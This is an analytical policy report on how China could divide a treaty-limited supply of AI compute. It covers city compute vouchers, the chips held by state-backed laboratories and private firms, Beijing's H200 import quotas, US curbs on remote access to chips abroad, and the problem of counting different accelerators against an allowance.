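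It is harder to tell whether vouchers lead to more AI development. In the autumn 2025 round, Shenzhen accepted contracts signed as early as December 2024. A firm could therefore receive a voucher for computing it had already decided to rent, in which case the subsidy would have saved it money without producing any additional training. Jiangxi requires officials to evaluate the results every year and the finance department to use the findings when it revises the policy, but the scheme is too new to have a full year of results. One way to measure the effect is to compare companies on either side of Shenzhen's age limit. Those just under a year old get a 60 per cent subsidy and those just over get 50, but the two groups are otherwise much alike. If the younger companies rent noticeably more computing, the extra subsidy is probably the reason.

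### From a subsidy to a ration

If a city wanted to use the same offices and forms to divide a limited amount of compute under a treaty, it would first have to issue vouchers for chip-hours instead of yuan. For an established firm in Shenzhen, the largest voucher supports 20 million yuan of rent. At the assumed price of 10 yuan an hour, that is 2 million hours on an H100, enough to run about 230 H100s for a year. If a treaty made compute scarcer and the price doubled, the same voucher would support only half as many hours. A voucher for 2 million hours would keep its value, provided that officials also had a rule for converting an hour on one kind of chip into an hour on another.

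Shanghai already counts computing this way when it checks claims. On the commission's form, companies enter the chip model, the number of cards, and the start and end time of each task to the second. In the worked example, a company rents 128 Nvidia A800s for 90 days, or 11,520 card-days, and uses 10,190 card-days. Reviewers can ask to see any entry in the original log.

The form also asks for the model's size and the amount of training data, which would help inspectors check a limit on training runs. As a rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter per token. One sample entry lists a model with 9 billion parameters and 25 billion tokens, which comes to about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, and 56 A800s running for 27.2 days. At their peak 16-bit rate of 312 trillion calculations per second each, those cards could have done 4.1 × 10^22 FLOP, about 30 times as much. The entry is only an illustration,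 but in a real log such a gap would mean that the cards had run very inefficiently or that the company had trained more than it reported. The threshold for advance approval in Scher and colleagues' draft, 10^22 FLOP, falls between the two figures.

A ration also needs a fixed total. Beijing comes close by issuing its vouchers in batches and stopping when each batch runs out, but this limits only the subsidy. A company that applies too late can still rent the same chips at full price. Under a real ration it would have to go without, so the state would need to forbid providers to sell computing to anyone without a coupon. It would also need a rule for firms that use their own chips. ByteDance needs no voucher to train a model in its own data centre, and a ration that covered only rented computing would leave such firms free to use as much as they owned.

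Providers would have to keep enough capacity free to honour the coupons. If a city issued a million card-hours for a 30-day month, providers would need about 1,400 cards running continuously, and more if many holders wanted to use their coupons in the same week. Shanghai took a small step towards this in a 2026 call for partners, when the city's data bureau and telecoms regulator asked suppliers to place computing under the scheduling of a city platform, report its type and size, and provide a stable service to local users, normally for at least a year. To back a ration, suppliers would also have to promise a set number of hours for coupon holders.

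Officials would then have to turn down applicants who met every condition. Beijing issues vouchers until a batch runs out. The same rule would be simple to apply to chip-hours, but it would favour companies with staff ready to apply immediately, and a hospital that needed a month to agree on its project might find nothing left.

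## State-backed laboratories and their access to compute

Compute vouchers are for organisations that rent computing power, but at least one of China's state-backed AI laboratories runs large machines of its own. These laboratories train models, draft standards and test the safety of AI systems. Under a treaty allowance, they would compete for chips with companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, and Beijing would have to decide how much commercial capability to give up for public research. It may have to give up less than this suggests, because the laboratories' known training runs are small relative to the country's total compute.

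### Four laboratories

The governments of Guangdong province and Shenzhen founded Pengcheng Laboratory in 2018 to pool resources for advanced research, according to *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a brief from the German think tank MERICS. Pengcheng is a "new research and development institute", a type of body that is meant to link laboratories with the market and can usually hire more freely than ordinary public institutes. It hosts the NDA's monitoring platform and has its own open language model, PengCheng Mind, which uses Huawei's software.

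Shanghai AI Laboratory, founded in 2020, has the same status. Its director, Zhou Bowen, used to work for IBM and the online retailer JD.com. According to MERICS's *Profile*, the laboratory has published tests of how well language models resist attack and whether they would help someone build weapons of mass destruction. In 2023 officials put it in charge of drafting national standards for large language models, with companies including Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei working under it. It also trains the Intern series of scientific models.

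The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a non-profit that started in 2018 with support from the science ministry and Beijing's municipal government. It drew attention in 2021 with WuDao 2.0, then one of the world's largest models, and now also develops open software for running AI on different makes of chip. Zhejiang Lab, in Hangzhou, was founded in 2017 by the provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba, one of the private companies that might lose chips to a public laboratory.

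### Where their chips come from

Pengcheng has the best-documented machines, which it calls Cloud Brains. The first, in 2019, used Nvidia chips. Huawei helped to build the second, Cloud Brain II. In *The Open Source Ecosystem and Data Sharing Security System*, the laboratory's director, Gao (2020), linked it to the NDRC's programme of major scientific facilities, so it is both the laboratory's own machine and a national project. Gao gave the peak rate of each of its Ascend 910 chips as 256 trillion 16-bit calculations per second. Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (2020) gave a target of 1,000 PFLOPS, which at that rate required about 3,900 chips, equal on paper to some 1,000 H100s.

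| Machine | Chips | Capacity in PFLOPS | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pengcheng Cloud Brain I | Nvidia | 100 | Running in 2019 |
| Pengcheng Cloud Brain II | Huawei Ascend 910 | 1,000 (target) | Installation in 2020 |
| Pengcheng Cloud Brain III | Huawei Ascend 910C | Up to 16,000 (plan) | Completion unconfirmed |
| Shenzhen city cluster | Huawei Ascend 910C in the second phase | 14,000 | Running in March 2026 |
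| Beijing public platform | – | Over 10,000 | Running in March 2025 |

The figure for the first machine comes from SHINE's *Huawei, PCL build Cloud Brain II, a new era in AI*. Caixin's *State-Backed Lab Picks Huawei Chip to Power Mega AI Computer in China* (2023) reported that Gao announced the third machine in November 2023 and said it would probably be the world's largest AI computing platform. China Economic Review's *Huawei chip chosen by state-backed lab to power AI computer* reported that the laboratory expected to open it around the end of 2024.

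Pengcheng may not have finished Cloud Brain III at full size by early 2026. In March, Global Times' *Shenzhen powers up new intelligent computing cluster* (2026) described a new city cluster as the country's first with 10,000 Ascend 910Cs. Cloud Brain III would have needed about 20,000 of these chips, at roughly 0.8 PFLOPS each. Pengcheng's machine may have been late or smaller than planned, or the newspaper may not have counted it. The planned machine may also have become the city cluster, although Global Times did not connect the cluster with Pengcheng.

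Laboratories can also get compute from a centre that a city builds for many users, as in Shenzhen, where companies, universities and research institutes sign up for parts of the cluster. The Beijing government's *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled* (2025) described a similar public platform for training very large models. BAAI would be an obvious customer, but so would dozens of companies in the city.

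Smaller research groups get computing power from whatever sources they can. In *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an image-generating model that they trained entirely on Chinese accelerators. They thank the server maker Sugon for about 80 PFLOPS of computing and Hunan province for a research grant. If the 80 PFLOPS figure is for 16-bit calculations, they had the equivalent of about 80 H100s. Several Sugon employees are also listed as contributors, so the company was probably a partner in the project and not just a supplier of computing power.

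Laboratories can also rent from telecom operators or cloud companies. Shanghai AI Laboratory has at least worked with China Telecom and China Unicom on training across distant sites. The total number of chips it can use is uncertain. LabIndex's *PJLab*, an entry in an online directory, claims more than 30,000 accelerators in one cluster but gives no source, so the figure could not be used to set a treaty baseline.

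### Whether laboratories come first

The best evidence of preferential treatment is the supply of hardware. Pengcheng got a place in a national facilities programme, and Huawei promised it a large number of 910Cs when the chip was still new. A start-up could hardly have arranged either. A laboratory with its own machine also decides the order in which jobs run on it.

Even a laboratory that owns its machine can run short of compute. Pengcheng's infrastructure helped Huawei develop PanGu-α, a language model with 200 billion parameters. Training started on 2,048 Ascend 910s, more than half the number targeted for Cloud Brain II. Partway through, the developers cut this to 1,024 to free the rest for other experiments, according to *PanGu-α* (2021). They judged the finished model under-trained. Because the model was Huawei's, the project also shows that a state laboratory's chips are not always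 used for public research.

Laboratories seem to compete with all other users for computing time at shared centres. DigiTimes reported in April 2026 that the first phase of Shenzhen's cluster was fully allocated, nearly 50 organisations had signed up for the second, and utilisation had reached 92 per cent. With so little capacity free, a laboratory would benefit greatly from a rule that gave it priority. Proving that such a rule is in use would require a contract that reserves hours for researchers, or a record of how long laboratories and firms wait to run similar jobs.

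Some state researchers have complained that compute is spread too thinly. According to MERICS, Zhang Yunquan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued in 2024 that the rush to build a hundred rival models had delayed "sovereign-level foundation models". He wanted the state to coordinate resources as it once did for nuclear weapons and its first satellite. His appeal is some evidence that state projects could not already take the chips they needed.

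Shared scheduling may eventually favour chosen users. According to a machine-translated report on the stockbroking platform Webull, Gao said in July 2026 that the national network would first serve selected groups, and that he expected this stage to last about five years. He appears to have meant groups of companies rather than laboratories, though the translation is not entirely clear.

### One laboratory model and its private rivals

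Shanghai AI Laboratory's published models allow a rough comparison of compute. In March 2026 it released Intern-S1-Pro, which has a trillion parameters but uses only 22 billion of them for each token. Training compute depends on this smaller "active" number. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) gives 6 trillion tokens of training, so at the usual six FLOP per parameter per token the total is:

6 × (22 × 10^9) × (6 × 10^12) = 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP

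However, the laboratory expanded the model from its predecessor, Intern-S1, which it had built on Alibaba's freely available Qwen3. *Intern-S1* (2025) says that the developers continued from existing models partly "to make better use of computational resources". Alibaba has said that it trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens.

| Model | Developer | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
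|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Intern-S1 | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 28 billion | 5 trillion, on top of Qwen3 | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| Intern-S1-Pro | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 22 billion | 6 trillion, on top of Intern-S1 | 7.9 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 49 billion | 14.8 trillion (assumed) | 4.4 × 10^24 |

On these estimates, Alibaba supplied about three-quarters of the compute behind Intern-S1-Pro. The figures leave out failed runs, experiments and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the number of active parameters in DeepSeek's model, but the token count is an assumption taken from DeepSeek-V3, and the real one could well be higher. Even with the assumed count, DeepSeek would have used more than five times as much compute as the laboratory did in its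 latest round.

That gap does not prove that the laboratory lacked chips. Reusing Qwen3 made sense whether or not chips were scarce, and a machine with Cloud Brain II's target capacity, running at 40 per cent of its peak, could process Intern-S1-Pro's 6 trillion tokens in about 23 days.

The laboratory's own tests compare Intern-S1-Pro with Kimi K2.5, a model of the same total size from the Beijing start-up Moonshot. Intern-S1-Pro scored higher on eight of nine scientific tests, some of them by a wide margin. The two were closer on general tests, but Kimi K2.5 was clearly better at programming, scoring 85.0 to Intern-S1-Pro's 74.3. The scientific lead deserves some caution because the laboratory trained its model on some of the same kinds of task and, in biology, on the data set that accompanies one of the tests. The lead may still matter to chemists who want a model trained for chemistry,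 but it is weaker evidence that the laboratory could match Moonshot at building a general model.

Both developers have since released newer models. *Intern-S2-Preview* (Bai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a scientific model for use as an agent, and *Intern-S2-Mobius* (Hua, Hong and colleagues, 2026) presents one that separates knowledge from reasoning. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and was very near the world frontier at its release, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). In one test of office work by AI agents, only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did better.

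Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would limit further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, for the laboratory as well as the companies. Each of the two Intern-S1 training rounds used about eight times that much. To repeat such a round under the treaty, the laboratory would need an exemption for science, however many chips Beijing gave it.

### Public research or private capability

The case against moving chips from companies to laboratories is that companies use them better. *Full Stack* (2025), by the American think tank RAND, credits private technology firms with most of the growth in Chinese AI. Its examples of foundation-model developers include only one public institution, BAAI. Chips taken from Moonshot or DeepSeek might therefore produce a less capable model in a laboratory. The move could also deprive laboratories of company models that they build on. Had Alibaba been unable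 to train Qwen3, Shanghai AI Laboratory would have had to find another base model or do several times as much training itself.

The argument for giving laboratories compute is that they do work companies have little reason to do. A company earns nothing from a standard that helps its competitors, and it has a stake in the results of safety tests on its own models. Universities also need compute, and few of their doctoral students could outbid a company such as ByteDance for a cluster. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, which the education ministry and the city founded in 2024, selected more than 800 doctoral students in its first year, according to Fan's *How Shanghai is pairing policy and clustering to scale artificial intelligence*.

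RAND also criticises China's allocation of AI chips among companies as inefficient. If this is right, a public reserve could be built from chips that their current holders use poorly, rather than from DeepSeek's best cluster.

The size of the reserve matters more than the principle of having one. One per cent of China's compute in September 2026 was about 26,000 H100e, more than Pengcheng planned for Cloud Brain III. In a single cluster running at 40 per cent of peak, those chips could repeat Intern-S1-Pro's last training round in less than a day. If ten times as much computation were allowed for experiments and failed runs, the work would still take only about nine days. Companies would lose little if each gave up one per cent of its compute to the reserve, but supplying all of it could cripple a single start-up. The trade-off would become severe if the laboratories tried to compete at the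 frontier, or if the treaty cut China's total compute far below what it has now.

Safety testing needs less compute than training but still needs large machines. If each parameter of Kimi K3 takes one byte, the model takes up 2,800 gigabytes, which is the memory of 35 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. A laboratory running a single copy would exceed the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s, so it would have to run the model in a monitored facility.

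Shanghai AI Laboratory has a conflict of interest because it both builds and tests models. Zhou has called for more investment in safety research, but he also wants to develop AI that matches humans in all areas. If Beijing gave his laboratory chips for testing, it would be wise to reserve them for that purpose, since the laboratory could otherwise use some of them to train the next Intern model. The laboratory also answers to the state, which makes it easier for officials to direct, but foreign governments may not trust its verdict on a Chinese model.

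### Military and security users

Public sources allege that state-backed laboratories have security ties but don't establish how much compute is involved. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) announced an investigation by the consultancy Strategy Risks into two such laboratories, one of them in Shanghai, and described both as embedded in China's surveillance apparatus. Shanghai has several AI institutes with similar names, so the one investigated may not be Shanghai AI Laboratory. The foundation campaigns against authoritarian governments, but its claim is specific enough to test. The US Commerce Department put BAAI on its export blacklist in March 2025, citing China's military modernisation, and BAAI objected.

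Neither allegation shows that the army or the police run jobs on a laboratory's chips, let alone how many hours they use. If they do run jobs there, a laboratory's request for research compute could cover work that Beijing would not want foreign inspectors to see.

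## Chips held by Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and AI start-ups

Private companies train most of China's best-known models, so they would have the most to lose if a treaty allowance were divided. Beijing has already rationed one scarce chip among them, deciding in 2026 which firms could import Nvidia's H200 and how many each could have. Beijing has much less control over the accelerators these companies rent abroad, which may provide a third of China's computing power.

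### How many chips, and whose

No reliable public count exists of the chips each company holds, so any estimate has to start with the national total. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI starts from the sales of Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and attributes to China all of Huawei's chips and those that Nvidia and AMD designed for the Chinese market. The world total is about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e), so the Chinese share is slightly more than 1 million, compared with around 5 million for Google alone.

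The ChinaTalk newsletter article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts more kinds of chip and estimates 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Most of its data run to about the end of 2025.

| Source of the chips | ChinaTalk's estimate, in H100e | Range | Included in Epoch AI's 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Yes |
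| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million | No |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Huawei's only |
| Used remotely in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | No |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable because the sellers publish accounts. ChinaTalk estimated the number of smuggled and rented chips by running simulations with thousands of random combinations of assumptions, and new information can change the results substantially. News of a single alleged smuggling plot, involving executives of the server maker Supermicro, raised the estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing Chinese models need, produced nearly the same total, which slightly increases confidence in the result but doesn't narrow the range much.

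The first three rows total 1.8 million H100e inside China. The official total for the same date is 1.59 million PFLOPS, or about 1.6 million H100s if that figure is for 16-bit calculations. The two totals are close, although ChinaTalk uses 8-bit rates and officials may have missed many of the smuggled chips.

Neither estimate divides the Chinese total by company, but spending gives a rough idea of who is buying. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that ByteDance planned to invest more than 200 billion yuan ($30 billion) in 2026. That is about 70 per cent of the three state telecom operators' total capital spending in 2025. ByteDance had earlier planned to invest 160 billion yuan, but part of the increase covers higher memory chip prices rather than extra computing.

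The latest figures for Tencent and Alibaba are less complete. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. At $35,000 each, that would buy roughly 125,000 H200s. Alibaba had planned to spend even more on Nvidia hardware overseas. It also has a long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, though its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in November 2026 that it might lower the target. If Alibaba filled 20 gigawatts with chips as efficient as those at OpenAI's campus in Texas, it would have about 17 million H100e, six times ChinaTalk's figure for all of China. Chinese chips need more power for the same work, so the real number would be lower.

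The company that owns a chip is also not always the one that uses it. When a developer rents chips from a cloud company, Epoch AI assigns them to the cloud company. Alibaba rents out accelerators as well as training its own models, so a register of owners would overstate what Alibaba uses itself. It could also miss a start-up such as Moonshot almost entirely.

### Where the start-ups get theirs

Moonshot rents its computing power and looks for it abroad first, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report published by The Business Times in late November 2026. Moonshot had arranged a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, in an Indonesian data centre, but reportedly scrapped the deal. It has since been looking for capacity in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers whether their processors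 could train its models.

A person familiar with the plans of Z.ai, another Beijing start-up, expects the new American restrictions to delay its next model, which suggests that it also depends on overseas capacity. It is less clear how much capacity it rents and from whom.

DeepSeek has used chips that Nvidia could sell legally. It trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia sold this version of the H100, which has slower connections, in China until October 2023. In July 2026, Chinese officials told DeepSeek and other companies that they could buy some H200s, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). DeepSeek is also reportedly developing its own chip.

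Some of the newest models may have come from better hardware. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had used Blackwell chips. The claim is unconfirmed. Even if it is true, the companies could have used the chips without smuggling them, because the US bars their sale to China but Chinese firms could rent them abroad until November 2026.

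### How Beijing divided the H200s

Beijing first intervened over the H20, which Nvidia designed for China after Washington tightened its export rules in October 2023. The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H200's calculating speed. Chinese customers had bought about 1.5 million H20s by April 2025, when Washington stopped the sales. ChinaTalk counts these as 224,000 H100e, but argues that an H20 may be more useful than an H100 for inference.

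In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip in China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. But on 31 July China's internet regulator had already summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip, and officials went on to discourage companies from buying it, though they didn't give each firm a quota.

They did with the H200, though it took most of a year. Trump allowed the sales in December 2025, and the U.S. and Chinese governments then took turns acting.

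| Date | Who acted | Companies and numbers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Chinese customs | All importers | Officers reportedly had orders to keep H200s out |
| Late January 2026 | Beijing | ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, over 400,000 together | Approvals did not turn into orders |
| By May 2026 | Washington | About 10 companies, up to 75,000 each | No deliveries |
| July 2026 | Beijing | Leading AI firms, possibly under 200,000 in total | Applicants had to state a number and a purpose |
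| August 2026 | Beijing | ByteDance and Tencent, 10,000 each | Delivered |

HotHardware's *China Shifts Stance On NVIDIA H200 Chip Imports During CEO's Visit* reported the customs block. The January approvals came with conditions that officials were still settling, and one source thought the conditions too restrictive for anyone to place an order, according to The Decoder's *China greenlights 400,000 Nvidia H200 chip imports for tech giants*. Beijing had earlier discussed making each importer buy a quota of domestic chips first. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that the American licences were ready in the spring, but the companies pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government.

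Beijing relented because its AI firms were running short of chips. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought it wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency. The first chips arrived in August, according to *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026). Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million by January, so the known deliveries amount to about 1 per cent of those orders. Demand may have fallen by the autumn, which would fit the US treasury secretary's remark in November that orders were few.

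The licences also restricted where the chips could go. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's American allowance at up to 100,000 chips by August, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that in practice this meant Hong Kong, which lacks the power to run them. Epoch AI estimates that an H200 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1.5 kilowatts. A firm that took 10,000 chips to the mainland and left 90,000 in Hong Kong would need over 130 megawatts there, not counting cooling.

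This is the closest China has come to dividing a limited amount of AI compute. Officials asked each applicant how many chips it needed and why, then allotted a number to named companies. Dividing a treaty allowance would require all of this. It isn't publicly clear which office set the numbers or why ByteDance and Tencent received the same amount. The two equal deliveries might reflect a rule of equal shares, or they might just be first instalments.

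A company that expects officials to cut its request has good reason to ask for more than it needs, and this may have inflated the 2 million orders somewhat. To judge the requests, officials would need records of how heavily each company used the chips it already had.

The larger difference is that the H200 licences controlled only one source of supply. If refused H200s, ByteDance could still buy Huawei chips or rent Blackwells in Malaysia, and it kept every chip it already owned. A cap on the total stock would prevent it from making up the loss elsewhere.

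### Overseas rental and the November 2026 curbs

For years Chinese firms could legally rent AI chips abroad that they could not import. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the US Commerce Department's export bureau had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Many Chinese firms rented capacity from data centres in South-East Asia. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expected remote access to provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk's figures already put the share above a third.

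Chinese firms seem able to use chips abroad for large training runs, and Reuters reports that Moonshot rents chips abroad to train models. ChinaTalk doubts they can, because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but distance matters little when the whole run stays on one site.

The bureau changed its position with a rule that took effect on 19 November. The BIS (2026) announcement says the rule aims to stop data centres in third countries from undermining the limits on shipments. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre outside China needs a licence if they know that the centre will provide a Chinese-headquartered company, or a foreign subsidiary of one, with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule can also cover chips already installed, if their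 owner starts renting them to such a customer. Data centres that already had Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

A chip's total processing performance is its peak rate, in trillions of calculations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. For an H100 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

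A limit of 760 H100s is far looser than the 16 in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. At 40 per cent of their peak rate, 760 H100s could do about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, roughly twice the estimated training compute of Alibaba's Qwen3. Linked data centres count together, but a company could apparently stay below the threshold at each of several unconnected sites by renting chips separately. It could still train a respectable model, but would struggle to run many experiments or serve many users at the same time.

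The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos and products people see. This should help ByteDance, whose apps depend on these systems, more than Moonshot. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless they go to American-owned companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with a narrower exception.

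The chip rule's effects are still hard to separate from those of other pressures. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. The rule took effect only that month, and one source blamed the delay partly on American companies' growing success at blocking distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. The rule could push the release into 2027. The evidence is more direct for Moonshot, which has released a major model about every six months and expects that interval to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Its next model, Kimi K4, could then slip to the middle of 2027.

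Tencent is considering moving up to half of its 2027 budget for buying and renting Nvidia chips to domestic suppliers, and Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar shifts. They may not find enough chips to buy, because Chinese factories cannot meet demand and TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese chip designers after the rule also closed an exemption they had used. Tencent's total spending is expected to fall in 2027, and its president, Martin Lau, said, "It sets everyone back in China."

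These accounts come mostly from unnamed people, and the companies are still waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. The rule's legal basis may also be open to dispute. The bureau had backed a bill to give it power over remote access, and WilmerHale points out that this suggests the bureau thought it lacked that power.

### Beijing's levers over private chips

Beijing has used purchase guidance more than any other tool to control compute. Guidance can be effective, as when ten firms with American licences to buy H200 chips held back without any published order. But it only affects future purchases, so a cap on chips that firms already hold would require a stronger measure.

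Cloud licences apply to chips that are already running, and MIIT could require companies to reserve some capacity for universities before it renews their licences. There is no public case of MIIT using a licence to redistribute compute. The licence covers cloud services a company sells, not its own use of chips, so Tencent could avoid the requirement by using more of its chips itself.

Officials have used power permits to limit computing, as Shanghai did when it divided 180 MW among new data centres in 2021. In June that year, Sichuan province also ordered power companies to stop supplying existing cryptocurrency mines, which were privately owned and full of specialised computers. Cutting power to an AI data centre would be much more awkward, because it would also stop every customer's work. An official could more easily tell the owner to run the centre at 80 per cent of its usual load and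 let the owner choose which chips to switch off.

State shareholdings give Beijing a say in some private companies. Since 2021 a state-backed investor has held 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, with the right to appoint a director. Observers usually see the stake as a way to supervise content, and no public evidence connects it to a decision about chips. The director could still tell officials what chips the company owns, which would help them check a register.

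Requisition is the most forceful option and the least suited to a permanent limit. Article 245 of China's Civil Code allows the state to requisition property for urgent needs such as disaster relief or epidemic control, but it must return the property and compensate the owner for any loss. Article 243, on permanent expropriation, covers land and buildings, not chips. A defence mobilisation law also allows requisition, but a peacetime treaty would hardly count as mobilisation. No known requisition has involved AI chips. Beijing would probably need a new law to take them permanently. It could instead leave ownership alone and limit how many chips each company may run.

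### Whose allowance a rented chip would use

ByteDance uses a large cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that it developed with the American company Oracle. If Oracle owns the chips, a treaty would have to specify whether they count against the allowance of China, Malaysia or the United States.

If chips counted against the user's country, ByteDance's share of the cluster would count against China. Moonshot would need part of China's allowance to rent chips anywhere, even if it owned none. Beijing would have to give quotas to users as well as owners, and it could check them only with records from the foreign companies that rent out the chips. The American rule of November 2026 is similarly based on where the customer has its headquarters. ChinaTalk also counts chips by user, so its total is 2.8 million H100e rather than 1.8 million.

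This counting rule could help China in the negotiations if countries received allowances in proportion to past use, because a million rented H100e would raise its baseline. Companies would then have a reason to rent heavily before the counting date. Chinese AI firms already tried to lock in overseas capacity in the days before the American rule, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). If the American rule cuts off much of that capacity before a baseline is set, China would lose most of this advantage.

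If chips were counted by owner, those ByteDance rents from Oracle would count against the American allowance, and ByteDance could expand without using any of China's. Washington would have to be willing to let a Chinese competitor use part of the American allowance, which seems very unlikely at present. Chips that Alibaba or Tencent owned in South-East Asia would still count against China, but either company could sell them to a foreign company and rent them back. That would lower China's total without changing who used the chips.

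Counting a cluster against the host country's allowance would be the easiest rule to verify, since inspectors can count machines in a building without knowing who the customers are. The registers of clusters in Scher and colleagues' draft seem to imply this approach. Malaysia may soon have some of the necessary data, because its trade minister has said that data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). But ByteDance would then compete with Malaysian firms and other tenants for Malaysia's allowance, and the government could favour its own companies or charge foreigners more. If Malaysia stayed outside the treaty, ByteDance's cluster there might not count against any country's allowance.

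Even a count by location would require agreement on what territory counts as China. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), but the terms for the H200s treated it as outside the mainland. With up to 90,000 chips per company assigned there, including or excluding Hong Kong could change China's total by several hundred thousand H100e.

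## Domestic-chip rules and the problem of counting different chips

Negotiators would also have to decide how much of the allowance each chip uses up, whichever country or company it counts against. This is difficult because China uses dozens of kinds of accelerator, and Beijing is adding to the mix by steering publicly funded buyers from Nvidia to Chinese makes, which differ widely in speed, memory and power use. As a result, two officials could honestly count the same room of chips and reach totals that differ by a factor of eight.

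### Published rules and reported orders

Shanghai's public guidelines of March 2024 set a goal of more than 50 per cent for domestic "computing and storage chips" in the city's intelligent computing centres by 2025, as quoted in PC Gamer's *China has reportedly told its data center operators to source more than 50 percent of their chips from domestic manufacturers*.

The national rules are known only from press reports. In August 2025 South China Morning Post's *China mandates more domestic AI chips for data centres* reported that publicly owned computing hubs across the country had to buy more than half of their chips from domestic producers. Its only source for the claim that Shanghai's quota had become national policy was an adviser to the data-centre industry. Three months later Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported a much stricter order, in a story Free Malaysia Today published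 as *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Under the reported order, new data-centre projects that had received any state money could use only domestic AI chips, and those less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them.

The 80 per cent target in the draft investment plan of 2026 is hard to reconcile with that order. If state-funded centres may not install any foreign AI chips, a plan that relies mainly on government bonds should have a target of 100 per cent. The order may have exceptions, or the target may cover more than AI chips. Bloomberg described it as covering "technology such as AI chips", which could include servers and network equipment. Bloomberg also reported that nine types of Chinese AI chip, from makers including Huawei, Alibaba, Biren and Moore Threads, passed an official security review in May 2026, which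 makes them easier to sell to buyers with strict security requirements.

Local governments can add an incentive. Longgang in Shenzhen, for example, encourages the companies it subsidises to use domestic chips. None of these measures clearly binds a private company that builds with its own money, but Beijing influences those companies through its guidance on Nvidia purchases.

### Who makes the chips

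Huawei dominates the domestic supply. ChinaTalk estimates that 904,000 H100e came from Chinese chipmakers, and it breaks that total down by company. Most of the company figures run to about the end of 2025, but some stop in June 2025.

| Maker | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 0.77 |
| Huawei, Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | 0.34 |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | 470,000 | 70,500 | 0.15 |
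| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 0.26 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | 0.17 |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | 200,000 | 25,800 | 0.13 |
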